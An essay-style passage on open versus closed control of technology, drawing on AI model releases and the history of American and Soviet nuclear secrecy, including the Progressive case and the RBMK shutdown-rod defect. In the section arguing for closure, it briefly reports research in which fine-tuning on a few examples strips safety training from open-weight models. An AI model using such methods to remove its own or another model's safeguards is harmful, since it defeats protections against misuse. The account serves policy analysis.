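# Open and closed control of powerful AI and energy technology

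## What open and closed control of a technology mean

A state or company that develops a powerful technology must decide how much of it to share. Under open control, outsiders may see how the technology works, use it and change it. Under closed control, the developer decides who gets access and what the public learns. Governments faced this choice in the 1940s, after physicists found that splitting uranium atoms could power a bomb or generate electricity. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it each time they finish training a model. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

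People often speak of open and closed as the two ends of one line, but the line mixes two separate matters. *Access* concerns who may obtain, run or modify a technology. *Visibility* concerns who may see how it works, how its owners govern it and how it has failed. Everyday things show that the two can come apart:

| | Outsiders can see how it works and fails | Outsiders cannot see how it works or fails |
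|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can have it** | A recipe in a cookbook: the reader knows every ingredient and may change any of them | A cola with a secret formula: anyone may buy a bottle, and only the company knows the recipe |
| **Only some can have it** | A prescription medicine: the patient needs a doctor's signature, while regulators publish trial results and side effects | A bank's fraud filter: only the bank runs it, and a customer whose card it blocks cannot learn the rule or the error rate |

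The bank's filter is an example of *opaque control*, in which outsiders can't see a technology's faults or the rules its owner uses to run it. The medicine is closed but not opaque.

AI has the same split. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if the public can get its weights, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. The accompanying annual index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100 on such disclosures, from the sources of their training data to the number of their users. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged 30. Four companies with closed flagship models, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, were in the same middle group and averaged about 40 (by subtraction).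 IBM, an open developer that also gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, scored 95, and Writer, whose flagship is closed, ranked in the top three.

Open developers as a group still disclosed more than closed ones. The scores partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. The index also counts only what companies disclose, whereas someone who has the weights can test a model for bias or compare its behaviour with the developer's claims without asking anyone. But the weights reveal far more about the finished model than about how it was made. An outsider who cannot see the training data may be unable to tell whether a model solved a test or had already seen the questions, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests.

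### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a scale from secret models to fully public ones, with several intermediate arrangements. At the closed end, everything stays inside the developer's organisation, and outsiders may not know the model exists. If they do, they can judge it only by the samples the developer chooses to show.

The next arrangement is a service, free or paid. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and people use it through a website or an app, where they can do little more than enter requests and see the answers. An application programming interface (API), a channel through which other software sends requests to the model, allows more. Outsiders can test the model systematically and build products on it, and some developers let them fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own examples. They can sometimes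 work out what the developer has withheld. For example, researchers used an evaluation tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to determine the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. The developer can still track use, limit it or cut somebody off.

Users can run an open-weight model without going through its developer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. A university can study the model's internal workings or fine-tune it for a language that the developer neglected. Anyone with the skill can also remove its safety filters. However, the largest models still need hardware that few people own, and users usually cannot rebuild a model from scratch because the developer withholds the training data and the full training code.

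Open-source AI, the most open kind, also supplies the training data and code. More than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM this way, and an outsider can search its data for the source of a bias or, with enough computing power, repeat the training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people also use "open source" for models that can be downloaded but come without these materials.

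A developer can also move along the scale in stages, checking for harm before each step, but a leak can disrupt this plan. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Even a scale with many steps is a simplification, because data, weights, code and documentation can each be open or closed to a different degree. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, therefore proposes a matrix.

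### The argument for openness

The general case for openness runs roughly as follows:

1. Every complex technology has faults that its makers have not noticed.
2. Makers are poor judges of their own work, and some have reasons to hide the faults they do notice.
3. People with other knowledge and other interests catch many of the faults that makers miss.
4. They can criticise only what they can examine.
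5. Whoever alone controls a powerful technology gains power over everyone who needs it, including the power to ignore critics.
6. So outsiders should be able to examine the technology, and more than one party should hold it.

The steps about error draw most on the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued that nobody can prove a scientific theory true, and that knowledge grows as people propose theories, try hard to refute them, and eliminate the errors they find. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he applied this idea to politics, arguing that because any ruler may be wrong, who rules matters less than whether institutions can limit the damage bad rulers do and remove them. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) warns that central planners can centralise power but not the knowledge scattered among many minds, and that if they silence criticism they lose the means of learning that the plan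 is failing.

One objection to openness is that visibility helps attackers as well as critics. In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy has the whole system, and that only the key, which users can easily change, should need to be secret. Too many people handle a system for its design to stay hidden, and replacing it is much harder than changing a key. Applied to AI, the principle counts against any safeguard that works only while its workings are secret. It does not settle whether to publish a model's weights, because a cipher's design does not by itself reveal any messages, whereas the weights give an attacker the working model itself.

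The argument about power rests on a fear of monopoly. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues in an essay on open-source AI that closed development may leave every school, charity and small business with only one company's offer, and that governments should treat decentralising AI as a goal comparable to antitrust. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, while users of an open model can set other limits. They concede that open weights are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing power less concentrated.

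The need for criticism and the fear of monopoly support different kinds of openness. Critics need to be able to see the technology, and sometimes need enough access to test it. Only the fear of monopoly is a reason to give wide access to the technology itself, so someone who fully accepts Popper's case for criticism could still oppose giving everyone a copy.

### The argument for closure

The opposing case also has six steps:

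1. A sufficiently capable model can help someone to do serious harm.
2. A public download reaches everybody, including the few who want to do harm.
3. Safeguards inside the weights do not withstand a determined user.
4. A developer that runs the model itself can watch for misuse, refuse users and repair a fault for everyone at once.
5. Nobody can recall published weights, while the owner of a closed model can always publish it later.
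6. So, for as long as the harm remains uncertain, the developer should keep the weights.

The claim about safeguards has good technical support. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples also defeated leading methods of making models forget dangerous knowledge. Wrongdoers do not all need the skill to do this, because a competent team can strip the safeguards once and put the altered model online. The most durable defence appears to be removing hazardous material from the training data, since users cannot reactivate what a model never learned, although they can still supply the missing information when they use the model. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights, co-wrote the framework,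 which makes these admissions more credible than they would be from a seller of closed models.

Open-weight models are also harder to correct. A company that hosts its model can correct it for all users overnight, but a correction to an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it, and the old copies keep circulating.

This argument depends heavily on *irreversibility*, the fact that nobody can recall published weights or knowledge, while an owner can release closed ones later. Uncertainty is then a reason to prefer the choice that can be undone. Popper's own politics lend this some support, since he preferred small reforms to sweeping ones on the grounds that people can correct a small mistake.

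However, the argument relies on closure being more secure than it is. Weights leak, as Stability AI's did, and users have overridden the safeguards of hosted models through fine-tuning services that the developers sell. Waiting also means that some research and products never come about. The step about monitoring and repair covers only what a developer *can* do, and outsiders need visibility to check whether the developer does it. The risk of misuse is a reason to restrict the weights, and perhaps to withhold the details of a weakness until someone has repaired it, but it is not a general reason to hide a record of failures or the rules for deciding who gets access.

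### Openness about what

Openness can take several forms, which both arguments treat as one. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 theoretical paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates these forms and considers how each would affect two problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that those who control it serve the common good.

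Openness about code and science lets more people use and improve the technology, and makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits. It also narrows the gap between competitors, which worried Bostrom most. If a safety method needs six more months of work after the rest of a system is ready, a team with a long lead can stop to do it, but a team whose rivals have the same algorithms may lose its lead to someone less careful. Shared algorithms also leave computing power as the main difference between competitors, which could favour governments and firms that are already rich.

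He considered openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided that it did not give away much else. He suggested that outside critics should help safety work most, because builders test a system's abilities more often than its safety and so can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. He saw mixed effects from openness about capabilities, meaning what systems can do now and what their makers expect next. It gives society time to prepare, but it may also spur on rivals. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, since competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. The physicist Niels Bohr had hoped to build similar trust between states when he proposed an "open world" in 1950.

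Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and had no measurements, but his distinctions have proved more durable than any forecast would have. In his analysis, a company could keep its code private and publish its safety methods and governance rules without contradiction. He also saw a problem with opening early and closing later, because openness that a developer can withdraw is not a credible promise to share. People who fear monopoly therefore want openness to be irreversible, which is what troubles people who fear misuse.

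### Marginal risk

How much weight misuse deserves depends on what the release is compared with. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. In an invented example, criminals in one country commit 200 successful frauds of a certain type each year, using search engines and older software. A developer publishes a model's weights, and the next year, with nothing else changed, they commit 220. Even if all of them used the new model, its marginal risk is 20 frauds, not 220. If the developer had offered the model only as a hosted service, some criminals would have got past its filters and the total would have been 212. Compared with that alternative, publishing the weights added 8 frauds.

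Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step test. An analyst names the threat, establishes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Their provisional analysis found low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws and considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. Those findings concern the models of early 2024 and are weak evidence about later ones. The test also leaves out the benefits of a release and dangers nobody has yet thought of.

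Another weakness, Tse and colleagues warn, is that small increases can compound over successive releases even if each release looks acceptable on its own. In the invented country, ten releases that each raised the number of frauds by ten per cent would take it from 200 to about 519. An analyst who compared each model only with the one before it would never see an increase of more than ten per cent.

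### Three questions for every case

Reactors and language models are very different machines, but the same three questions about control apply to all ten cases, four from nuclear energy and six from AI.

- **Who gained power?** The answer may be a state, a company, the owners of the necessary hardware or a wide public, and it can differ from what the people who chose the arrangement intended.
- **Who had to answer to whom?** Someone is accountable in the relevant sense if another party can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.
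- **Did anyone find the mistakes, and did anyone correct them?** Finding a fault takes visibility, while correcting it takes someone with both the authority to act and a way to reach every copy or every plant that has the fault.

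## American atomic energy: state secrecy and partial release

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret, through a wartime Army programme called the Manhattan Project. The bomb's existence became public on 6 August 1945, when an American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. Over the next 34 years, officials repeatedly had to decide how much of the technology to keep secret. They kept weapon design closed throughout but released much of what they knew about reactors in the 1950s.

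### The Smyth Report

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army published a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information* (2002), counts it as the third declassification of atomic information. The first two were the bombings, since Hiroshima showed that a uranium bomb worked and Nagasaki showed that a plutonium bomb did too.

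In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth justified publishing the report by arguing that citizens have the final responsibility for policy and can exercise it wisely only if they are informed. He did not expect most of them to understand the physics, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to other citizens.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and commissioned the report, also wanted it to limit what could be disclosed. His scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, drew up rules that let Smyth include a fact if readers needed it to understand the project, if others already knew it or could deduce it, or if it had no bearing on making bombs. In the foreword, quoted by Rocky Flats Facts, Groves warned that anyone who released more would face severe penalties. The report therefore showed thousands of former project workers what they could now discuss and, by omission,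 what they still had to keep secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, the historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), finds a tension between openness and secrecy throughout the report.

The choice of what to publish also affected what the public believed, since a partial release can mislead even if every fact in it is true. Physics was the safest part of the work to print, and chemistry and engineering were the most sensitive, so readers got the impression that physicists had made the bomb almost alone. *Princeton Alumni Weekly* credits Smyth with crafting "the defining myth of the Atomic Age".

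### International ownership

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy on international control. Acheson recruited a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency. Their work, the U.S. State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

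*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that rivalry between countries makes inspection unworkable as the only means of controlling atomic energy. A plant that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb, so if every country may own such plants, inspectors have to guess what each owner intends. Each country also hurries in case the others are cheating.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than individual nations, carry out all "intrinsically dangerous" activities. The Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies and own the plants that produced *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nations, universities and companies could continue research, medicine and other work that could not yield a bomb. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant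 in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would alarm the others without gaining a decisive lead.

Knowledge was harder to place under joint ownership. Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the other consultants accepted that sharing any American knowledge could speed up a rival's atomic program. But other governments could hardly negotiate about a technology they did not understand, so the plan called for disclosure in stages.

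President Truman gave the proposal to the financier Bernard Baruch, who took a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the Authority was running, while the Soviet Union, which had none, opened its mines and factories to foreigners. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Soviet opposition ended the negotiations in practice. Stalin's bomb programme was well under way, and he might never have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms.

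### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr thought that the negotiators were wrong to start with an agreement to control the bomb, because nobody would trust it. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published the private memoranda he had been using since 1944 to try to persuade statesmen. During the war, he wrote, the fear of being left behind had driven several countries to study atomic weapons in secret. Each government's secrecy then gave the others reason to fear the worst and speed up their own secret work.

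Bohr also argued that the country in the lead should offer openness while it still had something to give. He expected methods of production to become simpler soon, which would make any lead temporary. If the country waited until its rivals had invested heavily, the same offer would look like coercion. He wanted the openness to be mutual and to cover industry and military preparations as well as science. He thought inspectors could enforce an agreement because producing fissile material takes a large and distinctive industrial effort. Even a refusal would be useful, he argued, since a government that turned down the offer would be admitting that its cause could not bear examination.

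Winston Churchill was visibly irritated when he heard Bohr's ideas in May 1944. Franklin Roosevelt seemed encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill rejected telling the world about the project and ordered inquiries into whether Bohr was leaking information. Bohr went public on 9 June 1950, after Truman had approved work on a hydrogen bomb and 16 days before North Korea invaded the South.

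Bohr conceded that his proposal might seem utopian, and that openness would require some countries to change more than others. This was a serious weakness, because he was asking a police state to give up much of what kept it in power. The arms race he predicted happened, but that is limited evidence for his explanation, because the two governments were also in conflict over Germany and eastern Europe and might well have raced even with full knowledge of each other's arsenals.

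### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress was writing its own law during these negotiations. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill was fairly liberal about research. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told senators that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information to Soviet agents. Legislators toughened the bill and changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

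The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) moved control of atomic energy from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissile material in the country and every plant that could produce a bomb's worth of it in a reasonable time. It could distribute material for research or medicine, but never enough to any one applicant to make a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety rules. The Act also barred it from licensing any industrial use that would produce new fissile material. Since an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, this effectively ruled out private nuclear power.

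Congress put information under similar control by creating a legal category called *Restricted Data*. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret automatically. If an engineer at a private company worked out a better way to make plutonium, the law covered her idea from the moment she had it, even if she had never seen a government document. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" or "born classified".

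Congress also restricted inventors' patent rights. It banned new patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or weapons, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the Commission within 60 days. The Commission could require owners of patents on civilian inventions to let licensed companies use them for a reasonable royalty.

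Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended to harm the country, a jury could recommend death. Congress also let the Commission ask a court to stop a violation before it happened, a power that became important in 1979.

The same Act directed the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which science depends. But its definition of restricted data was so wide that researchers feared any finding they published might break the law, and by 1948 critics were urging the Commission to list what was not restricted.

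The Atomic Energy Commission reported to Congress twice a year and had to keep a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". The committee could summon witnesses and demand documents. These 18 legislators oversaw the Commission on behalf of the public, but voters could not see most of the information the committee saw and had little means of judging how well it did its job.

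### What secrecy achieved and what it cost

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence analysts had considered 1953 the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it. They also had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. A shortage of uranium probably delayed them more than a lack of information did.

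Klaus Fuchs did his most important spying for the Soviet Union during the war, so the Soviet bomb test of 1949 is poor evidence of how well the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 worked. The test does show that the tightest secrecy the United States had ever attempted failed against its main rival within a few years. Secrecy may have worked better against countries with fewer spies and smaller industries, but nobody can know what they would have built with full information.

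Even some of the people overseeing the programme found it hard to accept that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. A review of Wellerstein's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes a secret meeting at which congressmen debated whether they could trust the country's leading physicists, who agreed that the test had taken place.

The new law also strained relations with allies. Congress barred the Commission from exchanging information about industrial uses with any country until effective international safeguards existed. That shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

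It is harder to establish how much secrecy harmed American industry. Private companies could not build power reactors, and the Soviet Union and Britain both supplied nuclear electricity to their grids before the United States opened its first full-scale civilian plant in 1957. But the Soviet and British reactors also came from secret state programmes, and America had plenty of cheap coal, so secrecy can explain only part of the delay.

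The evidence that secrecy damaged decisions about weapons is stronger. The Commission treated its early hydrogen bomb work as so sensitive that it did not tell its own Military Liaison Committee, although the Act required it to keep that committee fully informed about military matters. Truman approved the weapon in January 1950 without a public debate. Two months later the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported that the design the decision rested on would not work. He and Edward Teller found a workable one only in 1951. In 1950 the Commission also made *Scientific American* burn 3,000 printed copies and change an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who knew more about the subject than almost any other potential critic.

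Secrecy also hid accidents. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. Weapons engineers concluded that a single safety switch had kept one of them from detonating. Experts inside the programme found the weakness and could work on it, but the people who lived nearby did not learn how close the bomb had come to detonating until decades later, so they could not ask whether such flights were worth the danger.

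### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 secrecy protected less than before, since the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to which governments would give nuclear material for peaceful use. He hoped to draw material away from weapons and win friends for the United States. American companies wanted to build reactors at home and sell them abroad.

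Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The new law gave companies and foreign governments access to nuclear technology on different terms, and left the controls on weapons almost unchanged.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactors** | No private power reactors | Companies may own and run them under licence |
| **Fissile material** | The government owns all of it | The government still owns it (until 1964) but supplies it to licensed companies |
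| **Patents** | None for weapons or for making fissile material | Allowed for civilian uses; none for weapons |
| **Other countries** | No exchange of industrial information | Material, equipment and some secret data, under formal agreements |
| **Restricted Data** | Secret unless the Commission finds publication safe | Still secret by default, with continuing review |

A company that wanted reactor data that was still restricted had to get security clearance for its staff. A foreign government that wanted American material or equipment had to agree in writing not to use it for weapons or any other military purpose, or pass it on without permission. Secret data could go abroad only under a specific exception until enforceable international safeguards existed, according to the policy reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*.

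The general public gained most from a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. Scientists from more than 70 countries presented over a thousand papers, many of them on work their governments had just declassified. The Americans flew in a small working reactor and displayed it. Soviet and Western physicists found that many of their secret measurements agreed, so each side had been keeping secret numbers the other already had. The papers also covered the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, a process needed for some advanced reactors and for a plutonium bomb. Governments kept fusion research secret for another three years.

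As a result, more groups gained power over atomic energy. Utilities and reactor manufacturers gained a nuclear industry, and the United States gained influence over countries that needed its fuel. But the Commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, until Congress separated the two duties in 1974. The Energy Department, which inherited the weapons work, has since regained a direct say over some new reactors.

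By 1979 about 70 power reactors were operating in the United States. In March of that year one of them, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission published its findings within seven months. It found that a valve had stuck open, as one had at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that an engineer's warning about how operators might respond had never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Licensing and public hearings had not ensured that the warning was passed on, but the industry could not easily hide the accident afterwards. The inquiry led to changes in training and a new system for sharing experience between plants.

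### India's explosion and the control of material

The worst result of release came on 18 May 1974, when India set off an underground nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The reactor used heavy water (which slows neutrons) from the United States. Indian scientists had extracted the plutonium in their own plant, using the kind of chemistry that governments had declassified. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

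The suppliers had relied on that promise. The deal was made before the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and it gave international inspectors no right to check the reactor. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test, and the main exporting countries agreed on common conditions for sales. In 1978 the US Congress required buyers of most American nuclear exports to open all their nuclear activities to inspection, but India still had its plutonium and experience.

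Inspection works because people can weigh fissile material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. Its books should show 105 kilograms. If inspectors find only 104, they ask about the missing kilogram. The Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so a single kilogram might be a measuring error or the start of a theft. The method becomes less reliable as plants grow. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure to within one per cent, its uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or about ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and visits.

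Knowledge of bomb design has been much harder to contain. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. But they had no plutonium, and making it requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant, which are expensive and hard to hide. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. At the end of the 1970s, the number was well under ten. Alliances and a lack of interest account for part of the difference, but control over material also gave diplomats more time.

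Software has no bottleneck comparable to fissile material. If someone copies a file of model weights, the owner still has the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Reactors use up their fuel, so a supplier can stop them by withholding more, but a downloaded model keeps working for as long as its user has suitable computers. Those computers are the closest equivalent to fissile material, but they are a weaker control because the chips that run a dangerous model are also commonly used to run harmless ones.

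### United States v. Progressive

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to examine the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading published material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, with the Energy Department's permission and without a security clearance. From this he pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy did more to keep citizens out of the debate about weapons than to keep foreign governments from building them.

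In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department for fact-checking. Officials replied that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication. The press lawyer Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government only had to show that the article fitted the legal definition of Restricted Data and that the magazine had reason to believe publication would harm the United States or help another country. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

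The defence replied that a diligent reader could find everything in public sources. One physicist swore that any competent colleague could derive the article's content from an encyclopedia entry by Teller. Bethe, testifying for the government, swore that the central ideas did not appear in the public literature. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren 1979), Judge Robert Warren agreed with Bethe. He accepted that some of the facts were public but held that the article joined them into a more complete and accurate account than anything in print. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because a country would also need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country some time by helping it avoid dead ends.

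Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, which a later court or legislature could repair, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo. He also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. When his offer of mediation failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to hold until a full trial.

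This is the argument from irreversibility in almost pure form, but Warren never estimated how likely the catastrophe was, or how much the article added to what a government with its own physicists could work out. If the imagined harm is large enough, the same reasoning can justify suppressing nearly anything. His point about technical details is stronger, since most arguments about how many weapons to build do not depend on how they work. But Morland claimed that the government was hiding information that was not really secret, and he could hardly show that without printing some of it.

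The trial soon produced evidence for his view. The defendants refused security clearances that would have limited what they could publish, so their lawyers could not tell them everything that happened in court. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a government report with detailed hydrogen bomb information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials said they had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not make it public. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that the government's statements in court had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which no reader could have known from the article alone.

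On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that described a similar design. Its writer, Chuck Hansen, was a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Few if any additional countries have built a hydrogen bomb since then, and there is no public evidence that the article helped one to do so. This suggests the article did less harm than the government feared, though a country that had used the article would have had little reason to say so.

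Much of Wellerstein's chapter on people who defied nuclear secrecy is about Morland and Hansen. In a review of his book, Secrecy News (2021) objected that he underrated reform from inside the government, above all the Openness Initiative that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary led from 1993 to 1997.

Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. Warren's finding was only preliminary, based on written statements without cross-examination, and a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the disclosures. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on the rule but left it in the law, and it still applies to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves.

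## The Soviet RBMK reactor: a known defect kept from its operators

The United States opened much of its reactor technology in the 1950s, while the Soviet Union kept its own largely closed. Soviet state bodies designed, built, ran and inspected the power stations, and officials hid accidents from the public and often from the staff of similar stations. The RBMK was a large type of reactor that only the Soviet Union built. On 26 April 1986, one exploded during a safety test at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe.

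According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the operators probably made the final power surge much worse by pressing the shutdown button. The reactor's designers had known for more than two years that the shutdown system could briefly raise the power, but nobody had told the operators.

### How the shutdown rods could raise the power

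A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons. Operators push them into the core, which holds the fuel, to slow the reaction and pull them out to speed it up. In an emergency, operators drive all the rods in at once, which engineers call a scram.

The RBMK's control rods moved up and down in channels of cooling water. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so it would still hold the reaction back a little if it filled the space left by a withdrawn rod. The designers therefore hung 4.5 metres of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, below the absorbing part of most rods. When an operator pulled a rod out, graphite filled most of the space it left, so moving the rod had a stronger effect on the power.

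The core was 7 metres high, however, so the graphite could not fill the whole channel. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below. A scram from that position worked like this:

1. The absorbing part of the rod entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there.
2. The graphite moved down and pushed the lower column of water out of the core.
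3. The bottom of the core now had graphite where it had previously had water, so fewer neutrons were absorbed and the reaction there sped up.
4. The rod moved at 0.4 metres a second, so it took about three seconds to push out the water. It needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

This was usually harmless. A rod already well inside the core had no water left beneath its graphite, so inserting it further slowed the reaction immediately. The defect became dangerous when operators had fully withdrawn nearly all the rods.

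Steam could then turn a small rise in power into a large one. As the power rose, more of the cooling water boiled. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Engineers call this a *positive void coefficient*. Most Western reactors rely on water to slow their neutrons, which makes the neutrons better at splitting atoms, so boiling weakens the reaction. In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, so the reaction could continue without the water.

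### What the designers knew

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at the first RBMK, unit 1 of the Leningrad power station, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing fault in the channel. The following May, a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, found that the steam problem remained unsolved and that the reactor needed a faster shutdown system. The commission's recommendations had still not been carried out in 1986.

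The Leningrad accident was a *precursor event*, a smaller failure that reveals a fault before the fault causes a large accident. The operators there had also been running the reactor with very few rods in the core. But the ministry did not share the real causes with the people in charge of other RBMKs, and the Chernobyl staff did not learn them.

Engineers discovered the rod defect late in 1983, while testing two new reactors, unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and unit 4 at Chernobyl. They measured the effect in units of β (beta). If a change pushes a chain reaction less than 1β above balance, the power grows fairly slowly, because the reaction depends on a small share of neutrons that appear late. Above 1β, the reaction can grow without those neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

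The Ignalina measurements were far below that threshold. The history website Forgotten Chernobyl publishes an unofficial translation of a letter of 2 February 1984 about them. Lowering a manual control rod from the top added at most 0.01β. Four automatic rods added 0.03β, and so did a group of 24 emergency rods. The letter describes earlier results from Chernobyl's units 3 and 4 as slightly smaller, without giving figures. When the engineers dropped all the rods together, including those already partly in the core, they saw no rise.

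The website attributes the letter to Ignalina's operators, but according to the translator's notes it came from NIKIET, the institute that designed the reactor. NIKIET's deputy head, Yuri Cherkashov, called the effect a "known phenomenon" and listed several remedies. Designers could lengthen the joint between absorber and graphite to remove the lower column of water, or use rods without graphite, an option they had previously rejected as insufficiently tested. In the meantime, he advised operators to fully withdraw no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside.

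The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the reactor, was more alarmed. It warned that a scram after a fall to half power might speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It too asked for new rods, and for a limit on how many of the existing ones could be fully withdrawn until the new ones were ready.

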